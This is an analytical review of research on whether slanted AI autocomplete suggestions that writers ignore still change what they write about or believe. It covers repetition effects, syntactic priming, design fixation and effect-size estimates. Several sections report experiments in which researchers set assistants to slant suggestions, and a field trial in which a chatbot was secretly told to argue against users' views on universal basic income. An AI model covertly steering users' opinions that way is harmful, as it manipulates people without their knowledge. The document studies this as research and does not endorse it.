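An opinion about a policy isn't true or false in the way a claim about lithium is. Riesthuis and Woods point out that a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues, which many researchers cite as evidence that repetition has the same effect on opinions, did not test opinions separately and that its key result was not significant. They therefore ran three preregistered experiments with 552 people in total.

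In the second experiment, 185 people sorted statements into facts and opinions. The opinions included "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime". When people later rated how truthful the statements were on a seven-point scale, repeated political opinions averaged 4.18 and new ones 4.14. Riesthuis and Woods had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.2 points would be too small to matter. They used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated size, and found that the effect of repetition was below that threshold.

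In the third experiment, a new group of 186 people sorted the same statements by topic instead. Repeated political opinions averaged 4.83 and new ones 4.71, a small but significant effect of about 0.13 SD. Riesthuis and Woods conclude that recognizing an opinion as an opinion protects people from the effect of repetition. Their results support this for general opinions, such as whether the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. For political opinions, the effects in the two experiments differ by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance.

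They also report that repetition made general opinions seem *less* true when they counted only the repeated statements that people had correctly sorted as opinions. But people had not sorted the new statements, which would have included some that they took for facts. The difference may arise because people find statements less true when they regard them as opinions.

Even the positive result does not show that attitudes changed, because people rated how truthful an opinion was, not whether they supported the death penalty. Someone can become more convinced that standardized tests hold applicants to the same standard and still oppose the tests because of the stress they cause. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, but they had only 12 results and excluded studies that asked people how much they agreed.

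### Liking what one has seen before

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most studies of illusory truth don't check whether repetition raises ratings of liking or importance as well as truth. If it raises them all, part of the illusory truth effect may be a general preference for the familiar. The paper's own test uses social media users simulated by language models, so its results aren't evidence about people.

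In 1968, Robert Zajonc described people's preference for things they have seen before and called it the mere-exposure effect. In a typical experiment, people watch a slideshow in which some Chinese characters appear nine times and others three times or once, then rate how much they like each one. Zajonc thought that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens. Others think that repetition makes things easier to process, which is called fluency, and that people either enjoy this ease or mistake it for liking.

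More than 100 experiments have found the effect. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found a moderate average effect when people saw many different items mixed together, but no significant effect when they saw only one item repeatedly. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, think this is because frequent items stand out from rarer ones. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking for these characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, but −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. In their own experiment, they varied both how many times an item appeared and how often it appeared relative to the others. Only relative frequency had a significant effect on liking.

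Liking does not keep rising, either. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rises with repetition and then falls. Hassan and Barber put the peak at about 62 exposures. If the curve were a simple parabola with its peak there, a single exposure would produce only about 3% of the maximum gain:

2 × (1/62) − (1/62)² ≈ 0.03.

Real curves may well rise faster at the start, but one glance at a sentence is still very little exposure by the standards of this research.

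The effect does not occur with every kind of item. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. People saw photographs of faces a varying number of times and then rated how much they would like each person. Repetition made no difference to the ratings, although the researchers followed procedures that had produced the effect in earlier studies.

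The evidence is weakest for exposure that people don't notice. Mrkva and Van Boven cite four papers suggesting that the effect is then smaller or absent. A well-replicated preference for characters that people could plainly see is therefore no reason to expect grey text to influence a writer who never noticed it. Before those papers, some psychologists expected unnoticed exposure to work especially well, since people who are unaware of it can't discount the familiarity it creates.

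### What could one passed-over suggestion do?

Suppose an AI suggests that tests hold every applicant to the same standard, and a writer reads this but types something else. If she sees the claim again, she will probably find it slightly more believable than if she had never read the suggestion. A single earlier reading can be enough, because the first reading increases belief more than later ones do.

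The effect doesn't seem to depend on repeating the claim in the same words. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for paraphrased statements and 0.36 for exact repeats. The difference was not significant, and the average for paraphrases came from only 16 results. Three differently worded versions of an assistant's argument may therefore count as three exposures if they keep the same meaning.

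Deciding whether to use a suggestion probably weakens the effect, but this depends on what the writer considers. If she considers whether the claim is true, she is doing what nearly eliminated the effect in the experiments. If she considers only whether it suits her style, her task is more like that of participants who rated how interesting a statement was. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed considered both truth and style. Rejecting a claim as false might even make it less believable later, although the studies that found this reversal mostly gave people outside information that a statement was false or its source unreliable.

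In laboratory studies, people generally have to respond to every statement they see, whereas a writer can ignore a suggestion. She may also know a good deal about schools and tests, and so need to rely less on how familiar a claim sounds. The effect can also appear only if she sees the claim again. A survey question about whether tests hold applicants to the same standard would repeat it, but one about whether tests should play a larger role in education would not. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether social media was good for society. Their assistant that favoured social media may well have suggested nearly that sentence, so repetition could have contributed a little to their result.

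No published study appears to have tested whether repeated AI suggestions that people don't accept make a claim seem truer or more likeable. In the closest experiment, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to reword social media posts from two disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 US election and the coronavirus. The experiment was preregistered and included 1,200 Americans. People in the repetition groups saw ten posts, seven of which made the same claim, either in identical words or in the AI's paraphrases. The paraphrases raised belief in that exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.29. They had almost no effect on belief in the broader story, though they slightly raised people's estimates of how many others believed it.

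This is a weak test of the illusory truth effect, as Dash and colleagues acknowledge. Most participants already thought the claims were false, and they didn't rate new and repeated claims side by side. But many people who use a slanted assistant also already have a view and don't see a mixed list of new and repeated claims. The experiment found little or no change in belief after seven exposures, and it may be a better guide to these users than the trivia studies.

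The mere-exposure effect is an even less likely explanation for a change of opinion. Liking for a familiar topic can't explain the shift in the testing experiment, because the control group also spent the whole task writing about standardized testing. An assistant that criticizes social media also mentions it as often as one that praises it, so familiarity should have made people in the 2023 study more favourable to social media whichever assistant they used, but the critical one made them less favourable.

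## Do ignored suggestions change what people write about?

Ignored suggestions probably change what some people write about, and there is better evidence for this than for a change of opinion. The main source is *Reactive Writers*, which combines interviews with an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. In the interviews, people described picking up topics from suggestions they had rejected. In the logged sessions, people wrote more in their own words about topics the AI had suggested. But the AI based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so the topics may have come from the writers themselves.

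### Judging a sentence instead of planning one

Nineteen people wrote a short post about social media with a slanted assistant and joined a video call straight afterwards. The interviewer replayed the session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning at that moment. Bhat and colleagues sorted the answers into three stages:

1. *Attention capture.* A suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and she stops planning her own sentence to read it.
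2. *Agreement-governed inclusion.* She decides whether to use it, and loose agreement is often enough. One person accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say".
3. *Post-hoc personalization.* She fits the idea to her own voice and experience by rewording it, adding examples or explaining why she holds it.

A suggestion the writer doesn't accept can still matter at the first stage, if it interrupts an idea she would otherwise have developed. It can also matter afterwards, as it did for the two writers who wanted to argue against the assistant. They took their topics from the AI but not their opinions. One decided to replace its praise of social media with text that was "much more negative", and the other argued the opposite side of a suggested topic.

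These interviews are good evidence that this sometimes happens, but they can't show how often. Only a few of the published accounts concern rejected suggestions, and the first of the two writers who argued back also accepted some text, partly to see how the tool worked. A replay reminds people of what was on the screen but not of what they thought about it, and asking what a suggestion made them think assumes that it made them think something. People can also wrongly deny that they were influenced. One writer denied any influence because they had turned some of the suggestions down.

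### What people wrote in their own words

The researchers looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in the logs of the 2023 social media experiment. For each of their twenty topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connectivity, they compared how often a person saw suggestions about it with how much that person wrote about it. They first counted all the text, then left out what the person had accepted from the AI.

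| Association with suggestions on a topic | All text | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on the topic per suggestion | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about the topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

The median post by someone with an assistant was 112 words long, 28 of them from the AI. Ten suggestions about loneliness would be associated with about 20 more self-written words on loneliness, or one longish sentence. If 20% of people who saw no suggestion on a topic wrote about it themselves, odds 1.65 times as high would raise that to 29%.

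Neither column isolates unaccepted suggestions, because self-written text includes what people wrote to build on suggestions they had accepted. One interviewee accepted two sentences, found them generic, and then explained from personal experience how social media connects people. That explanation would count as self-written text on a suggested topic, even though the writer had accepted the suggestion.

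The figures are also less precise than they look. The word-count analysis treats nearly 17,000 pairings of a writer with a topic as separate observations, although each writer supplies about twenty of them. In addition, people who write long posts pause more often, so they see more suggestions on most topics and also write more about most topics. This produces an association even if no suggestion influences anyone.

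### The writer steers the suggestions

The most serious problem is that GPT-3 was continuing each writer's own text. If a writer types "Teenagers spend hours alone in their rooms", GPT-3 will probably suggest something about loneliness. If she ignores it and writes the sentence about loneliness she already had in mind, the log contains both a suggestion and self-written text about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues added up suggestions and text over the whole session, so even a suggestion that appeared after she had finished with the topic would count.

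In the interviews, one participant was about to write that social media helps people with particular interests find each other, and the suggestions were "along the lines of what I was thinking". The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues also shows that writers steered the assistant, since its suggestions were less likely to support the view it was set up to promote when they completed a sentence the writer had begun.

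A slight tendency for suggestions to match what people have already typed is enough to produce the published result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people will write about loneliness whatever the assistant does, and the other 700 will not. Because the suggestions depend on what people have typed, half of the 300 see one about loneliness, compared with 38% of the 700.

| Suggestions have no effect | Write about loneliness | Do not | Share who write about it |
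|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a suggestion about it | 150 | 266 | 36% |
| Saw none | 150 | 434 | 26% |

The odds of writing about loneliness are (150/266) / (150/434) = 1.63 times as high among people who saw a suggestion about it. That is almost exactly the published figure, although nobody in the example was influenced.

Counting only the suggestions that appeared before a writer first mentioned a topic would help, but it would not be enough, because earlier sentences often show where a writer is heading. The error can also run in the other direction, because someone who accepts a sentence about loneliness may feel she has covered the topic and write nothing more about it herself. The researchers acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal" and recommend experiments on the mechanism.

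### Comparing the assistants

The same logs allow a better test because people were randomly assigned to the critical or the positive assistant. The critical assistant suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness far more often than the positive one. The two groups were about equally likely to write about loneliness at the start. An analyst can therefore compare how many people in each whole group wrote about loneliness in their own words, regardless of which suggestions each person saw.

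In the example above, 30% of both groups would do so, and the difference would correctly be zero. Now suppose instead that the critical assistant shows a suggestion about loneliness to 70% of its users and the positive one to 20%, and that 35% and 30% of the two groups write about loneliness themselves. The difference of 5 points comes from a difference of 50 points in who saw such a suggestion. If those suggestions are the only cause, seeing one raises the chance of writing about loneliness by

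5 / 50 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

That "if" is not trivial, because the positive assistant might also draw people away from loneliness by suggesting happier topics.

Bhat and colleagues report topics by group, but for all text, including accepted suggestions. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connectivity, friends and family. This is convincing evidence that a slanted assistant changes what people write about. It is much weaker evidence about ignored suggestions, because accepted suggestions made up about 31% of the text on average among people with an assistant.

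For self-written text, comparing the two assistants with each other would be safer than comparing either with the group that wrote alone. The researchers removed incomplete records and people with unusual writing or pause times, which left 91% of the group that wrote alone but 83% of each assistant group. They also divided that group's text into sentences but divided the text from both assistant groups into bursts between pauses, which could affect how many topics they found.

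With 423 and 406 people, the margin of error for a single topic would be about ±6 percentage points, so the test would need to combine several topics to detect a modest effect. The logs are public, so the test needs no new participants, but it would still mix the effects of accepted and ignored suggestions because people elaborate on text they have accepted. A new experiment could also use fixed suggestions written in advance, so that writers couldn't influence them.

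### Two smaller experiments disagree

One experiment found no sign that suggestions changed the text people wrote themselves. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 professional writers produce 300 short essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained on human feedback. Writers could press tab to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time.

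Essays written with InstructGPT resembled each other more than those written alone or with GPT-3, but the extra similarity came from the model's text. The phrases people typed themselves were about as repetitive as when they wrote alone, and the main points they contributed were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. If suggestions gave people ideas for their own sentences, their contributions would probably have been more alike with InstructGPT, because its continuations resembled each other nearly twice as much as GPT-3's.

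This is only indirect evidence against a large effect. Neither model was instructed to favor a side, so the suggestions presumably followed the writers more than a slanted assistant's would. The researchers measured how similar the essays were but did not check whether people wrote about topics from suggestions they had declined. They also warn that the points people contribute to a co-written essay are only a subset of those they would have made alone, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. In a sample of this size, a difference that isn't significant could still be real.

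The 2026 study by Welzel and Vincent points the other way, but its results are mixed. Each of the 47 participants did one task about the O. Henry story with an AI suggestion and a different task without one. In the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer, and people who saw it shared more of its vocabulary than those who didn't (overlap scores of 0.128 and 0.104, a difference of 0.9 SD). In the creative task, the suggestion was a set of bullet points, and the scores were 0.087 and 0.082, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the match in sentiment was significantly higher with the suggestion in both tasks.

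Each of these comparisons has only about two dozen people per group. The ten people who did not report using the suggestion are the relevant group here, but they are far too few to draw conclusions from.

Earlier research on these tools was mostly about text that people accepted. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) summarizes a study in which people wrote online profiles with GPT-2, and adopting suggestions on particular topics changed how they presented themselves. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) gave an early hint about rejected suggestions. Fourteen amateur writers in India reviewed one film without suggestions, then another with suggestions from a model trained on favourable or unfavourable reviews. They used parts of suggestions even when they disagreed with the whole, and the suggestions sometimes changed their plans for the review. But the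 study aimed to describe how people write with such a tool, and the review with suggestions always came second.

### Repeating a sentence's structure

There is much stronger evidence that people repeat the structure of sentences they have recently read or heard. Psychologists call this *syntactic priming*. Someone who has just read "The girl gave the boy a ball" is more likely to describe a picture with "The man gave the dog a bone" rather than "The man gave a bone to the dog".

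Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, collected 73 papers with more than 5,000 participants. The odds of using a structure were 1.67 times as high after a sentence with that structure as after one with the alternative, an effect of about 0.28 SD. For example, people who use a structure 50% of the time after the alternative would use it 63% of the time after the structure itself. When the sentence people produced also shared an important word with the earlier sentence, such as the verb, the odds were 3.26 times as high.

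The literature on syntactic priming looks reliable, unlike the literature on social priming. Mahowald and colleagues found that most significant p-values fell far below 0.05, as expected when an effect is real and studies have enough participants. They estimated an average power of 82% for experiments on the basic effect, though their analysis covers only published papers, which could inflate that average somewhat. For experiments on what makes the effect stronger or weaker, they estimated only 53%. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children* (2024) found little evidence of selective publication for the main effect.

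The effect was not clearly different when participants repeated the first sentence aloud, heard it or read it silently, so a writer who reads a suggestion and rejects it could still reuse its structure. Putting other text between the two sentences weakens the effect a little, from odds of roughly 1.7 to 1.4, and nearly eliminates the extra effect of a shared word. The effect was also weaker when people completed written sentences, which is the closest of these tasks to typing an essay.

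A writer can borrow the grammar of a suggestion without agreeing with it. After reading "Tests give every applicant a fair chance", she may write "Essays give rich families an advantage" instead of "Essays give an advantage to rich families". Her sentence could just as well belong to an argument against testing.

### Copying the flaws of an example

For ideas, the closest established effect is *design fixation*, in which designers who have seen an example reuse its features and consider fewer alternatives. Jansson and Smith first demonstrated it in 1991. According to Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly's *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, Jansson and Smith asked designers to create a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the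 brief. They repeated the example's features more often than participants who saw no picture, even when told to avoid particular features.

This closely resembles a rejected suggestion, because the designers reused features they had reason to leave out. It also goes against the idea that people copy examples only because they think the examples are good. But the researchers, not the designers, had ruled the features out, and a picture that a researcher presents before the task gets much more attention than grey text that disappears when the writer types.

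Later experiments found similar effects when people invented toys and imaginary creatures, and among psychology students with no design training. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, review this work and describe some limits. One series of experiments found that designers copied only examples that used principles from their own field. Perttula and Liikkanen's own earlier study found that copying was most common when the examples contained common ideas. If the same holds for writing, a suggestion is most likely to influence people when it raises a topic they might have thought of anyway, which also makes its influence hardest to detect.

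Perttula and Liikkanen also doubt that designers copy without realizing it. Designers may reuse part of an example on purpose because it works and lets them concentrate on the rest of the problem. People who have seen a common idea can't list it as a new one, so they may produce a narrower range of ideas even if they aren't fixated. This second explanation accounts for the loss of variety, but not for why an example's features appear more often in their ideas than in a control group's.

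Neroni and colleagues criticize the usual method because its tasks are so open-ended that judges have to score the designs subjectively. The evidence is therefore weaker than it is for sentence structure, though several teams have found the effect by comparing people who saw an example with people who did not.

### Why topics are more likely to change than opinions

A suggestion can change what a writer covers by bringing a topic to mind while she is deciding what to write next. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require her to agree with the suggestion. To change her opinion, the suggestion must also persuade her, or lead her to write something that persuades her. In the 2023 experiment, the assistants shifted what people wrote more than twice as far as their later survey answers, which fits this difference. However, both results include people who accepted suggested text.

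The effect on topics is also related to two established effects, the repetition of sentence structures and design fixation. But there is no trustworthy estimate of the effect for suggestions that people ignored. The odds of 1.65 are probably too high, because writers steered the suggestions and elaborated on text they had accepted. The evidence for an effect on particular words is even weaker, because the study that found more shared vocabulary included many people who had used the suggestion.

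A suggestion could clearly change what people write about and still leave their average opinion almost unchanged. Suppose a suggestion leads 10 of 100 people who ignore it to write about its topic, six to support the AI's claim and four to rebut it. If all ten move equally far towards the side they argued for, the average opinion shifts only as much as if two people had moved towards the AI's claim.

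## How large is the effect on opinions likely to be?

No published experiment reliably measures how far unaccepted suggestions shift opinions, so an estimate has to come from related results. A reasonable estimate is about 0.1 SD immediately after a writing session in an experiment, and about 0.02 SD among people who write about an issue in everyday life. The everyday figure is much lower because effects found in surveys usually shrink under ordinary conditions. The best recent example of this shrinkage is a field experiment on a chatbot that argued with its users without telling them.

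### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was to argue only when a conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction.

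Eight weeks later, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. People in one of the groups without the instruction then each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinions by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The overall covert effect passed the one-sided test in the preregistered plan (p = 0.025), but a true effect of almost zero would also fit the data. The 1-point shift was well within the range expected by chance, and so were the differences in all seven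 weekly surveys during the eight weeks.

Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

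### The effect on people who heard the argument

To estimate the effect on people who did encounter the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people whom the instruction had reached. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

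The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.136. The divisor was 51 points, not 60%, because some mentions of UBI did not argue the assigned side. The method assumes that those mentions changed nobody's opinion and that the instruction had no influence by any other path. If neutral mentions had some effect, 0.068 is slightly too high.

This method can't isolate the effect of unaccepted suggestions in the co-writing experiments. Dividing their average effect by the share of people who accepted some text requires assuming that suggestions don't affect people who accept none, which is the question being studied.

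The rarity of persuasive conversations, which Velez and colleagues stress, explains less than half of the tenfold gap between the effects of covert and open conversations. Counting only people who heard the argument doubles the covert effect from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, which is still only about a fifth of the open effect. One likely reason is that the chatbot said less about UBI in covert conversations, where its sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open ones. Another is that people answered the survey minutes after an open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention.

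The trial found no larger effect on people predicted to give the chatbot more opportunities to argue, but it could not have detected the increase expected if every persuasive conversation had the same effect. The researchers made these predictions by replaying people's conversations from the first four weeks. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78. With the same effect per conversation, the effect on the top third would be only about 0.03 SD larger, and with some 850 people in each third, the margin of error is about ±0.09.

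### Reading a reply and typing past a suggestion

People in the trial probably paid more attention to the chatbot's argument than writers pay to autocomplete suggestions, because they had asked the chatbot a question and presumably read its reply, while a writer may never look at the grey text at her cursor. But the argument was an aside in a conversation about something else. An autocomplete suggestion is about the question the writer is answering, and another may appear the next time she pauses.

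The trial also mainly tested direct effects on opinion. Its users had no essay on UBI to write, so the chatbot had little chance to change their minds by changing what they wrote. And the chatbot always argued against the user's view, while a writing assistant with a fixed slant will match the views of some users, whose opinions have less room to shift.

Some parts of the trial's design made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, paid people to keep using the chatbot, and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. Other parts of the design reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately restrained, the models had no extra training in persuasion, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

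Arguing harder puts users off because they notice it. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 SD).

### How much survives outside a survey

AI can persuade people who talk with it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters in text conversations. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which a suggestion of two dozen words can't do.

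Getting people into such a conversation is much harder. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement on Meta's platforms, 73 sent the chatbot more than one message.

In survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, campaign advertisements and chatbots were about equally persuasive. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if people saw the same videos as YouTube advertisements they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so it is very uncertain how much to discount survey results.

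Better data exist for *nudges*, changes to how a choice is presented that don't alter people's options or incentives, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with those in 126 trials covering 23 million people. The 126 included every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. On average, the journal nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points, while those in the government trials increased it by 1.4 points, or 16% as much.

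It would be wrong to conclude that a real effect loses five sixths of its size on leaving the university. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Without that exaggeration, the average in journals would have been about

8.7 − 0.7 × (8.7 − 1.4) = 3.6 points,

and the government trials achieved 39% of that. Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves. Academics more often dealt with people in person, for example, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

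Forecasters tend to miss this shrinkage. In *RCTs to Scale* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the median forecaster expected the government nudges to raise take-up by 4 points, almost three times the true figure. Nudge practitioners were much closer, with a median forecast of 1.95 points. So the experts Chen and colleagues consulted could also have been too optimistic about how much of a survey effect survives.

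### An estimate in three steps

The estimate is a product of three numbers:

effect in ordinary use = effect of co-writing × share due to seeing alone × share that survives ordinary use.

1. *Effect of co-writing: 0.2 SD.* This is a measurement. It comes from the survey answers in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues and covers everyone who had an assistant.
2. *Share due to seeing alone: a quarter to three quarters.* This is a guess about how much of the effect would remain if people saw the same suggestions but could not insert them. A share of zero is hard to defend, because arguments that people merely read sometimes persuade them. A share close to one is also unlikely. In the 2026 testing experiment, a static list of the AI's arguments had less effect than autocomplete, and several established theories predict that people are influenced by what they write themselves.
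3. *Share that survives ordinary use: 10% to 40%.* This range is borrowed from other kinds of persuasion. The field trial suggests about 10% for everyone assigned to the covert chatbot and 19% for people who heard its argument. The median expert said 14%, and the nudges suggest 16%, or 39% after correcting for selective publication.

The first two numbers imply an effect on opinions of 0.05 to 0.15 SD at the end of a writing session, with a midpoint of 0.10. The table shows how the everyday effect depends on the two uncertain shares.

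| Share due to seeing alone | Effect in the session (SD) | If 10% survives | If 20% survives | If 40% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The middle estimate is 0.02 SD, and the highest is twelve times the lowest. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. The discount for ordinary use adds the most uncertainty because its highest value is four times its lowest, compared with three times for seeing alone.

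On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2, an effect of 0.02 SD is 0.024 points. The average would move that far if about one writer in 40 moved a full point towards the AI's side and nobody else moved.

These figures are averages over everyone who writes about an issue while seeing a slanted assistant's suggestions, including people who would have accepted some if they could. The opinions of people who never accept suggestions could well shift less, if they read fewer suggestions or disagree with more of them. The discount also has to account for differences between the experiments and everyday use. People at home may pay less attention than paid participants, they also hear from friends and the news, and a commercial assistant is unlikely to lean as far to one side as those in the 2023 experiment.

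### Reasons to expect more

The starting value could be too low, because the shift Dolan reports for the testing experiment may be about 0.4 SD. Starting from that value would double every figure in the table, raising the session effect to 0.1 to 0.3 SD and the middle everyday value to 0.04 SD.

Some field effects are also larger than the one Velez and colleagues found. In an experiment with American users of X in summer 2023, seven weeks of the platform's algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 SD, according to one of the researchers in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. A feed is like ignored suggestions in that people can scroll past a post without endorsing it. But it delivers far more political material than an autocomplete tool. The algorithmic feed also led users to follow conservative activists, so their own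 choices added to what they saw. Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, did little to their views, according to Nature Asia.

Recent exposure may matter too. In the UBI trial, 24% of respondents had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. In this subgroup, the covert instruction shifted opinions by 0.099 SD, about the same as the middle estimate for a writing session. But Velez and colleagues analyzed this subgroup only after seeing the data, and they warn against interpreting the result as causal because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in it.

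### Reasons to expect less

The share due to seeing suggestions alone could be close to zero if people change their minds mainly because of what they write, or if most writers don't read the suggestions they pass over. It could be negative in people who notice the slant and argue against it. Part of the 0.2 SD effect might also come from participants who gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues consider this unlikely, because only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about. If such answers did account for half of the effect, every figure in the table would be half as large.

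AI persuasion has had little visible effect on elections, which is a broader reason to expect a small effect on opinions. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied.

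The reply rate is good evidence that people are hard to reach. The election result is weak evidence about effects of the size estimated here, because a shift of less than a point could not be detected with a polling error of four points. People can also ignore an advertisement or a text message more easily than words that appear in the sentence they are typing.

### From standard deviations to percentage points

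Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that people say yes to a policy when their opinion lies above some threshold. If they are about evenly divided, a small shift changes the share who say yes by roughly

percentage points = 40 × effect in SD.

The session estimate of 0.05 to 0.15 SD then corresponds to a shift of 2 to 6 percentage points, and the middle everyday value of 0.02 SD to 0.8 points. Shifts are smaller on lopsided questions because fewer people are near the threshold. If 90% of people already agree, a shift of 0.02 SD changes agreement by about 0.35 points.

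The conversion from standard deviations to percentage points is rough, and measured shifts can be larger than it predicts. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of participants who called social media good for society by 10 points, but the bell curve predicts about 8 from the effect of 0.22 SD. For the open conversation about UBI, it predicts about 14 points, and Velez and colleagues measured 21.

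Whether a 0.8-point shift matters depends first on how many people write about the issue with the same slanted assistant. If 10 million people did, a net 80,000 answers would change. If every voter did, and then voted according to their new opinions in a two-way contest, the winning margin would change by 1.6 points, enough to decide a close race. If only 5% of voters did, the margin would change by 0.08 points.

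The lower figure is probably more realistic for most political questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterms. Rates could be higher among people who use an assistant to write social media posts or letters to officials, but people who write about politics tend to have the firmest opinions.

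Science News describes the worry that large numbers of people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position. That would require the model to lean the same way for nearly everyone. If half of all writers use an assistant that favours standardized testing and half use one that opposes it, shifts of 0.8 points in opposite directions cancel out in a national vote, though each group's opinions have still moved. Chance errors in individual suggestions also tend to cancel out across millions of users, but a slant caused by a company's hidden instruction does not.

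Small effects would also matter more if they built up with repeated use. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* makes this argument about biases in language models, which reach people through billions of interactions. However, ten shifts of 0.02 SD add up to 0.2 SD only if each one lasts until the next and later suggestions work as well as the first. In the UBI trial, the weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks. Most participants heard the argument only a few times or not at all, so we can't infer from the trial what would happen to someone who writes about the same issue every day.

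## How long would the effect last?

The co-writing experiments measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing, so they can't show how long the shift lasted. The best guide is how quickly related effects fade. Roughly a month after people first see a number, a claim or an AI's argument, 20% to 60% of the initial effect remains. If seeing suggestions shifts opinions by 0.1 SD at the end of a writing session, perhaps 0.02 to 0.06 SD would remain a month later.

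### Anchored estimates after a week

Most anchoring experiments ask for an estimate straight after showing the number, but a few add a delay. *The durability of anchoring effects* (Mussweiler, 2001) found that the number's effect was as strong after a week as at first. *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates* (Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues, 2008) used a similar design and found that the effect had weakened. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* (Killingsworth and Izbiky) describes both results and reports its own test with 176 people, in which a three-minute delay, filled by a comedy video, made no significant difference. A test with so short a delay doesn't settle what happens over a week.

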